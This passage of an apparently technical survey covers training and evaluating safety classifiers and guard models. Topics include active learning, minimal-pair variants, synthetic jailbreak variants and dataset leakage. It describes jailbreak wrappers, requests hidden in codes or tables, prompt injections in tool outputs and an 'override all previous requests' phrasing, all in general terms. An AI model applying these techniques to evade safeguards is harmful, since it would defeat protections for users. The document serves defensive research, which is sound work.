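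The test of the system started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. Each of three rounds then selected about 2,000 prompts from 500,000. A second test repeated the process with random selection.

| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
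| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

About 40% of the actively chosen prompts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The highest ratio of active to random rates, 22.3, is the least certain because its random rate, 0.03%, amounts to about two prompts out of 6,000 (three rounds of 2,000).

After three rounds, active selection had improved the classifier more than random selection in every category. Markov and colleagues put the improvement in AUPR at up to tenfold for rare categories. AUPR can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain must have started from 0.1 or less, which means the classifier had barely worked on those categories before.

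The experiment tested the three selectors together, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty contributed. The second selector simply finds more harmful examples, which might explain most of the gain. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, improved a model this way by having people label 900 comments that the model had most confidently placed in the two classes it handled worst. The model improved especially on one of those classes. The study tried borderline comments only afterwards.

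Like extra copies of attacks, active selection raises the score of every prompt. If it raised the harmful share of the training data from 3.4% to 40%, a prompt's score would rise from 5% to about 50%, so a developer should set the threshold on a random sample of traffic.

Actively chosen prompts make a misleading test set for the same reason. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to correct for uneven sampling when estimating how common harmful content is. The system samples more of the items that a model predicts are risky, then weights the sampled items to compensate. An item that had a one in ten chance of selection would count ten times. This works only if every item has some chance of selection and the system records that chance, so it can't correct a test set that contains only the most uncertain prompts.

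Reviewers may also need to recheck prompts that already have labels. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged examples where the model disagreed with the label and audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled every flagged example.

### Google's experiment with under 500 expert labels

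Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, used active learning to train classifiers of unsafe advertisements at Google. Their method looks for places where the current model confuses the two labels:

1. A language model labels a large set of ads, following a written description of the problem (clickbait, for example).
2. A program clusters the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, those labelled benign.
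3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds ads that lie very close together but have different labels.
4. Human experts label these pairs. If there are too many, pairs that cover more of the space get priority.
5. Some of the experts' labels go into a test set and the rest are used to fine-tune the model, which then starts the next round.

Steps 3 and 4 combine uncertainty with diversity. Unlike methods that take one example from each cluster, they keep both members of a close pair, so they are well suited to finding minimal pairs. But they can find a pair only if the model already gives its members different labels.

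Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of ads on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 40 of 100 ads unsafe and agree on 90. Then c is 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, and κ is 0.79. If each calls five ads unsafe and they agree on 96, c is 0.905 and κ is 0.58. Kappa scores are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of unsafe ads.

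The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on an easier task and a harder one. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels for each task. The others trained on about 400 expert-labelled ads for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

| Agreement with experts (κ) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
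| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 56% on the easier task and 65% on the harder one. The smaller model's agreement hardly changed, but it matched the baseline with far fewer examples.

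The reduction in these experiments was about 250- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. The counts also exclude 150 to 250 test ads per task, and pairs of experts rated the ads, so the easier task needed about 1,300 expert judgments.

### Was it the selection or the labels?

Google's experiment changed several things at once, any of which could have raised agreement. The selected ads were more informative and had much better labels, and about 40% of them were unsafe, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads.

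Krause and Chang report that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when experts agree at a kappa above about 0.8. The classifier learns where the boundary is from a close pair of prompts with different labels, but if the reviewer swaps the two labels, it learns the distinction backwards.

The test ads may also have favoured the models trained on expert-labelled ads. They came from the same selection process as those training ads, so they were unusually confusing in similar ways. The results don't show how the models compare on ordinary ads.

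Two more training sets would separate the causes. In the first, experts would label 400 randomly chosen ads, with unsafe ones sampled more often to reach the same 40%. In the second, crowd workers would label the 400 selected ads. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses a similar design to study hate speech on TikTok. It compares human labels with language-model labels on comments chosen in the same way, and it compares active selection with random selection, using up to 530 labels. It also includes 25,000 language-model labels to test whether quantity can make up for quality.

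### One verdict for a whole cluster

A reviewer can also label one item from a cluster and let a program copy the verdict to the rest. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 400 million image ads from a 30-day period, with a language model instead of a person as the reviewer. The team selected suspicious images, removed duplicates and sampled for variety, which left about 400,000 images for review. Copying the verdicts to similar images doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

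A passed-on verdict can be wrong because the reviewer made a mistake or because the two items really deserve different labels. If the first happens with probability e and the second with probability d, independently, the chance of a wrong label is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)d

With e at 5% and d at 3%, 7.7% of passed-on labels would be wrong. The error rate could be much higher for prompts that share a wrapper. If d were 20% because the wrapper carried both harmful and harmless requests, 23% of passed-on labels would be wrong. Qiao and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on how they represented images for clustering, but they don't report a separate error rate for passed-on labels.

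Mistakes can also persist, because their system stores some reviewed images, gives their labels to new near-duplicates, and skips images that the language model has already reviewed. A harmless image mislabelled as harmful could therefore keep blocking similar ads without being reviewed again. The system also uses labelled images to find candidates for the next round, so the mistake could waste later reviews.

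*Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation* (2018) describes a safer rule, in which an expert looks at the cluster and labels it as a whole only if most of its members belong to the same class. For a large cluster of prompts, a reviewer could check a few at random. If 20% of the cluster deserves a different label, checking five prompts gives a 67% chance of finding at least one that does.

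*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, used similarity to find candidates for labelling. The team looked for ads that are offensive only in response to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" shown to someone searching for a child's graduation dress. They spread the "offensive" label from known ads to similar ones, then used those to find borderline cases. People labelled several thousand of these. A misleading similarity at this stage wastes one review instead of producing a cluster of wrong labels. The team had earlier tried oversampling their few offensive examples, but this helped only a little and often amplified labelling mistakes.

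### Where active learning fails

Prompt F in the invented pool is a bomb request written in an unfamiliar code. The classifier gives it a 3% chance of being harmful, so ranking by uncertainty puts it near the soup recipe. Neither clustering nor the diversity term gets it into the batch. Classifiers are often confidently wrong about attacks unlike any in their training data, and developers most need to find those attacks.

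*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) compared eight active-learning methods with random sampling when only about 1% of texts belonged to the target class. Some of the starting sets left out known subgroups of that class. Almost every method found the missing subgroup in news articles, but on hate speech, methods based on uncertainty found less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did.

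Discriminative active learning did better on hate speech, recovering 55% of the missing subgroups without a significant loss of F1. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then chooses the texts that look least like anything labelled so far. Silcock and Löwe also found that overall scores did not show these differences. A developer could therefore adopt uncertainty sampling, see F1 rise and not notice that a type of attack was still missing. Jailbreaks differ from hate speech, but new jailbreak wrappers create the same kind of missing subgroup.

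A second detector that works differently can also help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a monitor that recognises a jailbreak by checking whether it makes a model answer requests known to be harmful. Of the jailbreaks that the main classifier missed, 57% produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those, or about 43% of all the misses. Reviewers could start with prompts on which the two detectors disagree.

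Selecting the prompts a model is most uncertain about also tends to pick outliers. In *Gandalf the Red*, the tool increasingly chose edge cases as labels accumulated, such as English sentences with a few foreign words for the category of non-English prompts. Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) found a more serious version of this problem in models that answer questions about images. Active learning often did no better than random selection because it kept choosing groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer. It worked better after they removed those questions from the pool.

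Some prompts are uncertain because people disagree about them. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* uses Civil Comments, a dataset that gives the share of raters who called each comment toxic. If half the raters called a comment toxic, even a perfect model would give it a probability of 0.5, and one more label would teach the model very little. For such prompts, it is better to clarify the policy than to buy more labels.

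An actively chosen dataset also reflects the weaknesses of the model used to choose it. David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace (2019) tested active learning on several language tasks and found that its advantage over random sampling varied with the task and the model. Training a different type of model on the chosen examples did not consistently work better than training it on a random sample of the same size. Developers of guard models often change the underlying language model but keep the labels, so part of each batch they label should be chosen at random. Those prompts don't depend on any model's weaknesses, and developers can use them to estimate how common each type of attack is in real traffic.

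## When do near-duplicates made on purpose improve a classifier?

Once reviewers have labelled a prompt, a developer can write variants of it instead of paying for more labels. These variants change only what the developer chooses, unlike near-duplicates that collect by accident. The classifier learns which words matter from variants that reverse the original's label, and what to ignore from variants that keep it.

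Variants add training data, so a classifier trained with them often outperforms one trained without them. Few studies have run the harder test of whether variants help more than the same number of new base prompts, meaning prompts that aren't variants of anything already in the dataset.

### Variants with the opposite label

Suppose a training set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the phrase "without her knowing" appears in 30 of the harmful prompts and three of the harmless ones. Then 91% of the prompts with this phrase are harmful, so a classifier can lower its loss by treating the phrase as a sign of harm. It may then flag a question about planning a flatmate's birthday party without her knowing.

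Suppose the developer has time to write 30 more harmless prompts. If these resemble the existing harmless prompts, about one of them will contain the phrase, and the harmful share of prompts with the phrase will fall only to 88%. If the developer instead writes a harmless twin for each of the 30 harmful prompts, that share will fall to 48%. The phrase is then almost useless for predicting the label, and the classifier has to rely on words that differ within each pair, such as "text messages" and "birthday party".

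However, the 30 twins cover no new subjects, while 30 new prompts might cover as many as 30. Pairs should therefore help more when misleading words cause most of the mistakes, and new prompts should help more when the dataset lacks whole subjects.

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton made this kind of training data well known in 2019. They paid people to edit film reviews just enough to turn positive ones negative, or the reverse. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did much worse on the edited ones, while those trained on both versions did well on both.

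Later experiments compared edited examples with new ones. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained with edited examples generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and could be less reliable on difficult tests. Daniel Khashabi, Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal (2020) found that, for yes-or-no questions about a passage, edited questions were a better use of money than new ones if they were moderately cheaper to write. So edited examples can be worth making on a fixed budget even if each one improves the model no more than a new example would.

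### Pairs of images

In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made minimal pairs of images. They took unsafe images from an existing dataset and used an image-editing model to remove only what made each one unsafe, such as a weapon. Another model checked the edits by answering about five yes-or-no questions on each, and rejected 72% of them. The researchers then rejected 23% of the remainder, which left about 22% of the edits. They ended up with 1,510 pairs.

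Eight existing models were 0.2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original dataset. The most common mistake on a pair was to label both images safe.

Helbling and colleagues tested the edited images as training data by training probes on four image encoders, which are models that turn images into vectors. They started with 2 to 32 images per class and then added edited versions of the unsafe ones. This improved both F1 and AUROC on ordinary held-out images, so the benefit wasn't limited to edited images. The paper reports these gains only in plots, without giving numbers. It also doesn't test larger training sets, so the edited images may or may not be as useful to a developer with thousands of labels.

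The edits also made the training set bigger. With 32 safe and 32 unsafe images, adding one edit of each unsafe image increases the total from 64 to 96. The experiment didn't test adding 32 unrelated images instead, which might have helped as much. The result is encouraging for developers who train probes on very few labels, but it may not hold for prompts, which are quite different from images.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

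A developer can make an opposite-label variant of a harmful text by replacing its harmful phrases with harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) replaced the harmful phrases in 2,500 WildGuardMix prompts with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance. A language model then filled the slots with harmful words in some versions and harmless words in others.

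Human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened version still seemed harmful. As with Google's close pairs of ads, a wrong label makes the classifier's boundary less accurate in the place where the pair was meant to make it more precise.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on their data to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones helpfully. The effect on false alarms, meaning refusals of harmless prompts, varied by model. After fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B complied with 4.3% of harmful test prompts, down from 21.5%, but it refused 28.4% of the matched harmless prompts, up from 2.7%. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused 13.5% of harmless prompts, down from 23.2%. The researchers didn't train a model without the harmless versions, so the experiment doesn't show how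 many false alarms those versions prevented.

Harmless prompts can also resemble attacks without being matched to a particular one. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) gives the example of a harmless question about translating a historical novel. The question ends by telling the model to override all previous requests, as jailbreaks typically do. Datta and Rajasekar included difficult harmless prompts like this in a test set.

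Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu used similar prompts in 2024 to train InjecGuard, a prompt injection detector. After a first round of training, they gave the detector single words and word fragments and noted which ones it flagged. A language model then wrote harmless prompts containing those words, and Li and Liu trained the detector again with these prompts included. They also built a test of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. The accuracy of existing detectors fell to about 60% on this test, while InjecGuard did much better. This approach doesn't require a matched attack for each harmless prompt, and it targets words that the detector has misjudged.

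Anthropic's written rules serve a similar purpose. Sharma and colleagues included rules about harmless content, so that a harmful category such as purifying restricted chemicals had a related harmless one, such as explaining school chemistry. Their first classifiers blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. For the next version, they greatly expanded the rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and added more kinds of variant. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rules about harmless content, because several things changed at once, including the subject of the rules.

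Edited prompts can also introduce new cues. If a language model writes all the harmless twins and often adds a word such as "legally", a classifier may learn that the word means a prompt is safe. Wu and Wei used a program to balance words within their pairs and prevent this, but some words were still much more common on one side.

### Variants with the same label

Same-label variants keep the request harmful, or harmless, and change something else. The table lists the usual methods.

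| Method | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording | A softer wording may no longer ask for anything harmful |
| Translation | The language | The translation may lose the harmful meaning |
| Template filling | The person, object or place in a slot | The new words may change the label or make no sense |
| Wrapping | The text around the request | The classifier may learn to flag the wrapper itself |

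The last problem arises if a developer wraps only harmful requests. Every training prompt with that wrapper is then harmful, so the classifier can label these prompts correctly from the wrapper alone. Putting some harmless requests in the same wrappers prevents this and makes the wrapped prompts close to minimal pairs.

Each method can produce a variant that no longer fits the label it inherited from the original prompt. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in their test prompts by comparing the answers that a model without safety training gave to the original and transformed versions. They discarded the transformed prompt if the answers had too little in common. The same check would work on training prompts, but it requires generating two answers per variant.

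### Variants against exact copies

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies the case of a company that has seen only a few successful jailbreaks of some type and wants to block others like them quickly. It compares training on variants of those jailbreaks with training on exact copies, keeping the amount of training data the same.

Peng and colleagues started with one observed jailbreak from each of six types. A language model summarised how each jailbreak worked, then wrote others in the same style for different harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per type. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, on these variants and on harmless prompts from WildChat. They then adjusted its threshold to keep its refusal rate at the original level.

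For comparison, the same guard was trained without variants, on a dataset that repeated each observed jailbreak until it was as large as the one with 1,000 attempts per type. Attacks on the chat models protected by this guard succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% for the guard trained with variants. Both datasets had the same number of rows and the same observed jailbreaks, so the difference came from the content of the variants.

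Another defence in the paper was a logistic classifier trained on prompt embeddings, which resembles a probe. Training on variants roughly halved the success rate of attacks against it. The fine-tuned guard benefited much more, perhaps because only fine-tuning can change the model's inner layers.

Peng and colleagues also tested modified versions of each attack type. For example, they trained the guard on requests in two kinds of code and tested it on a third, and trained it on requests hidden in tables or computer scripts and tested it on ordinary paragraphs. With one observed jailbreak per type, the fine-tuned guard reduced successful attacks by 93.6% on these unseen versions, compared with 99.6% on new attacks of the familiar kind. The guard therefore learned more than a fixed wording from the variants, though each test attack still belonged to a type it had trained on.

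The low rate of false alarms is less certain. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from WildChat, and few ordinary users put their requests in jailbreak wrappers. The guard could have learned to flag every prompt in the style of an observed jailbreak, even if the request was harmless, and this test would hardly have shown it. The harmful requests in both the observed jailbreaks and the tests came from AdvBench. No request was in both sets, but AdvBench contains so many near-identical requests that some test requests probably closely resembled those in the observed jailbreaks.

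The experiment did not compare the copies with 1,000 independent jailbreaks of each type. A company that has just discovered an attack wouldn't have those, so copies are its realistic option. There is some indirect evidence that new attacks are more useful than variants of one already seen. Most of the defences improved when they had more observed jailbreaks to work from, even though the number of generated attempts stayed at 1,000 per type.

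Successful attacks against the fine-tuned guard also fell by about 40% when the strongest language model tested wrote the variants instead of the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady across the models in between. Going from no variants to 1,000 made a larger difference.

### Does it help to use more kinds of variant?

Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of transformation generally improved detection. They transformed both harmless and harmful examples, changed the instructions that precede a conversation, and combined several methods in one variant. A separate system generated new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including long attacks made by filling templates.

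The published results don't show whether Anthropic would gain more from writing another transformation or from generating more base requests. The finding about variants came from comparing a few kinds of variant with many, not from comparing variants with new requests. The separate experiment on dataset size doesn't settle this either, because it used subsets of data that already contained variants.

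### One case in several formats

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) changes the format of an example instead of its wording. It started with 1,000 cases from four public datasets, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. A language model turned each case into a longer conversation and into records of AI agents (models that use software tools) carrying out tasks. Together with the original prompts and replies, this gave 8,482 training examples, more than two-thirds of them agent records.

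They used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard with 600 million parameters that had been through Qwen's own safety training. Besides the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss, which moves the vectors of related examples closer together and those of unrelated ones further apart. For an example i and a related example p, the loss is

−ln [exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ/τ)]

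Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over the examples compared with i (including p), and τ is 0.07. Two examples count as related if they come from the same case and have the same label.

If the related example has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and a single unrelated example has 0.8, the loss is 2.91. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.06. The guard thus learns to give a prompt and an agent record similar vectors when they describe the same case. This loss uses the link between variants as an extra label, whereas a deduplication program would use it to delete all but one of them.

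A third loss penalises the guard for being more confident about an example than the other versions of the same case justify, with a smaller penalty for being less confident. The table shows F1 on three tests with formats or policies absent from the training data.

| Training | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (agent records and a policy) | DynaBench (conversations and a policy) | Average |
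|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Variants, classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Variants with contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Variants with all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Ordinary training on the variants accounts for about 32 of the 45 points gained, and the contrastive loss adds the other 13. The confidence loss hardly changes F1, but it cuts the average gap between the guard's confidence and its accuracy from about 30 percentage points to 8.

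Removing only the single-agent records lowered average F1 by 3.2 points, and removing only the plain prompts lowered it by less than 0.2. But the single-agent records made up 47% of the dataset and the plain prompts 12%, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of removing more data.

Training on the variants did not improve the guard's classification of ordinary prompts. On the four prompt datasets that Pham and colleagues tested, average F1 was 78.9 before the extra training and 78.5 after it. Qwen had trained the original guard on far more than 1,000 cases, so it may have had little room to improve on ordinary prompts. The variants did help it classify formats that it had hardly been able to handle before.

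The experiments don't include a guard trained on 8,482 unrelated cases divided among the same formats. Such a guard would train on just as many agent records and cover many more requests. It couldn't use the contrastive loss, which requires variants, so it would have to make up about 13 points through variety alone.

### Generating new requests instead

A language model can also write new harmful requests that aren't variants of existing prompts. In HarmAug (Seanie Lee and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote harmful requests, another wrote replies, and a large guard model labelled the results. A guard with 435 million parameters, trained on the original and generated data together, achieved an F1 comparable to that of guards with more than 7 billion parameters.

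HarmAug compares its method with others, including a much simpler one that makes variants by swapping, deleting or replacing random words. HarmAug's method did better, which favours generating new requests over making shallow edits. The result doesn't show whether generated requests would also beat careful paraphrases, or whether the same number of requests written by people would have worked better.

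### Rewrites against other data in equal numbers

The closest thing to an equal-number test is *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three chat models with 3,000 examples from one source at a time. The five sources were simple rewriting by a language model, three public collections of safety data, and IMAGINE, the paper's own system for generating varied jailbreak-like prompts. The table gives the average success rate across five kinds of attack.

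| Source of the 3,000 examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53% | 46% | 35% |
| Simple rewrites | 46% | 45% | 27% |
| Anthropic-HH | 45% | 17% | 21% |
| Anthropic-HH-Golden | 41% | 17% | 24% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41% | 14% | 28% |
| IMAGINE | 39% | 18% | 16% |

Simple rewrites did worse than the public data in eight of nine comparisons. The difference was large for Llama-3.1-8B, where the rewrites had almost no effect, but small for Qwen2.5-7B. The published rates all come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests that each attack was tested on about 50 prompts. Gaps of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

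Adding rewrites to Anthropic-HH could even make a model more vulnerable to attack. One of the five attacks hides a request inside an invented scenario. With the rewrites added, its success rate rose from 30% to 46% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 56% to 96% against Llama-3.2-1B, compared with training on Anthropic-HH alone.

These results favour different data over plain rewrites, but variety may not be the only reason. The public collections also contain different answers, and this kind of training depends on comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one. A prompt classifier uses no answers, so the advantage of different data could be smaller.

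### Many prompts, few kinds

Generated datasets can grow very large without becoming much more varied. A language model given the same instruction thousands of times tends to repeat the same subjects and phrasings, and a template keeps the same sentence pattern no matter how many different words fill its slots.

Neuwinger and colleagues turned their 2,500 original prompts into about 1.8 million, or 720 for each. They translated every template into up to 44 languages, wrote two paraphrases in each language and filled in each version five times. More paraphrases or fillings brought diminishing gains in diversity and quality.

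They measured variety as the number of different fillings divided by the total number of fillings. This ratio was about 0.7 for the harmful slots and 0.94 for the harmless ones, and no single filling made up more than 1% of the harmful fillings in any language. The fillings are quite varied by this measure, but the ratio ignores the text around them and would be the same if all 1.8 million prompts used one sentence pattern. The dataset is much less varied by its number of original prompts, which is only 2,500.

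The Vendi score from the section on near-duplicates can combine the two. The table shows how many completely different prompts a request's variants are equivalent to, assuming every pair of variants is equally similar.

| Variants of one request | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 63.0 |

Increasing the number of variants from 10 to 1,000 adds about as much variety as one new request when their similarity is 0.9, and as much as 58 new requests would when it is 0.5. A developer who wants more variety should make the variants less alike before making more of them.

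Liu, Sheng and colleagues trained IMAGINE's six generators one after another, each with a loss that pushed the embeddings of its prompts away from those of the earlier generators. Other terms in the loss kept the prompts on a harmful subject, because writing nonsense would be the easiest way to increase that distance. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on Anthropic-HH alone, one attack that modifies jailbreak templates succeeded every time. Adding simple rewrites to the training data lowered its success rate to 94%, while adding IMAGINE's prompts lowered it to 10%. The differences were smaller for the other attacks, and greater distance between embeddings did not always improve protection. For Llama-3.1-8B, IMAGINE's prompts alone gave slightly worse protection on average than the public collections.

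Embeddings can also understate how much a small change affects a model's output. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested seven chat models on their held-out WildGuardMix prompts, many templates led to a harmful answer with some fillings and a refusal with others. These templates produced between 60% and 100% of all the unsafe answers, depending on the model. Testing only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could get a harmful answer. If safety classifiers are equally inconsistent, they will still misclassify some variants that a deduplication program would remove as redundant. A developer can find these variants by scoring all of them with the current classifier and keeping those whose scores differ most from their labels, after checking that the labels are right.

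## How well do classifiers recognise attack phrasings they were not trained on?

How well a classifier appears to recognise new phrasings depends heavily on how the developer divides the labelled prompts into training and test data. The usual method is a random split, with perhaps 80% of the prompts for training and 20% for testing. If the dataset has ten versions of each request, almost every test prompt has another version in the training data. The chance that it has none is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Even with only two versions of each request, 80% of the test prompts have their other version in the training data.

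Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attacks when it has trained on another version of the same request, and 70% when it hasn't. It would score about 99% on a random split, and the developer would discover the 70% rate only when attackers wrote new kinds of request.

### Ways to split a dataset

Other splits keep related prompts on the same side.

| Split | What it keeps apart | What can still be on both sides |
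|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | Copies, paraphrases, wrappers and the style of each source |
| By cluster | Near-duplicates that the similarity measure finds | Near-duplicates that it misses, and the style of each source |
| By source | Whole datasets, with their style and labelling rules | Prompts that two datasets took from the same place |
| By attack type | Whole techniques, such as role-play or codes | The requests inside the attacks |
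| By date | Older and newer prompts | Old wrappers that people still use |

A jailbreak belongs to two clusters, one for its request and one for its wrapper. Ensuring that the training and test sets share no requests or wrappers means discarding some prompts. With 100 requests in each of ten wrappers, a developer could train on 80 requests in eight wrappers (640 prompts) and test on the other 20 requests in the other two wrappers (40 prompts). The remaining 320 prompts combine a training request with a test wrapper or a test request with a training wrapper, so they can't be used in either set.

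Splitting the data by date is closest to real use, since a deployed classifier receives prompts written after its training data. But a popular wrapper can still appear in both the training and test sets, whatever the cut-off date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks use one of 76 wrappers, an average of about 39 per wrapper.

### Checking a split for leakage

A nearest-neighbour audit can check any of these splits. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, ran one for a guard that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. They compared 7,000 training examples with five test sets:

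1. Turn every instruction into an embedding.
2. For each test instruction, find the most similar training instruction.
3. Count the test instructions whose nearest neighbour is above a threshold.
4. Do the same search within the training data, to see how similar its own examples are.

At least 99.7% of the instructions in every test set had no training neighbour with a similarity of 0.90 or above, but at a threshold of 0.80, up to a quarter of the instructions in one test set did have one. Step 4 avoids thresholds by measuring the average similarity to the nearest training instruction, which was 0.64 to 0.74 for test instructions and 0.78 to 0.83 for training instructions. The test instructions were therefore less similar to the training data than the training instructions were to each other.

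The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. On one test set, up to 29% of the examples had a training neighbour with a similarity of 0.90 or above. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing the 186 of 3,000 fine-tuning examples with overlapping tools and retraining. Average F1 on four test sets barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.1, though it rose by 4.2 points on one set and fell by 3.6 on another. Retraining is a more useful check than similarity scores alone because it measures whether the overlap inflated the results.

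Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, acknowledge a leak of the kind a random split creates. They trained a router, a small classifier that decides whether a prompt needs a large guard model or a small one will do. They added seven paraphrases of each training example and set aside 10% of the training data for tuning, but didn't record which paraphrase came from which example. Versions of the same example could therefore be in both the training and tuning sets. Their six test sets were separate, so the leak didn't directly inflate the published scores. It could still have led them to choose worse settings, because a router that had memorised its training examples would have scored well during tuning.

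### Eighteen datasets, each held out in turn

A held-out-source test measures a classifier on a dataset that contributed nothing to its training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) started with 18 datasets and held out each one in turn, a method called leave-one-dataset-out. The datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with harmless questions and office emails. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds of training and testing.

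The classifiers were probes on four language models. For comparison, Fomin also used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into five equal parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
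| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on held-out datasets than under cross-validation, though the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by slightly more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about four of every 1,000 comparisons under cross-validation and 88 of every 1,000 on held-out datasets. Part of this drop may arise because the held-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ.

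The problem did not show up on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, where the probe's AUROC was 0.997. On Mosscap, the set of password attacks, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the official test set but 79.4% when it had not trained on any of the dataset. On another dataset, which mixes attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, where guessing would give 50%. On a third it fell by only 1.2 points, so the size of the drop is hard to predict.

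Detection of unfamiliar attacks also varied between models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a held-out AUROC of 0.910, no better than the probe on the 8-billion-parameter one. In Wu and Wei's experiments, error fell steadily as the monitored model grew, but their jailbreak tests used familiar wrappers.

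### Why do the scores fall?

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can label all the office emails harmless by recognising their style, without detecting whether they contain an attack. Fomin tested whether datasets can be recognised this way by training another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. This classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's own inputs, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time using inputs from a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into a larger number of more interpretable features.

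Fomin then looked for features that the probe used as shortcuts. If w is a feature's weight after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.6 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.3. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 did for Gemma-3-27B. But deleting the 14 Llama features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

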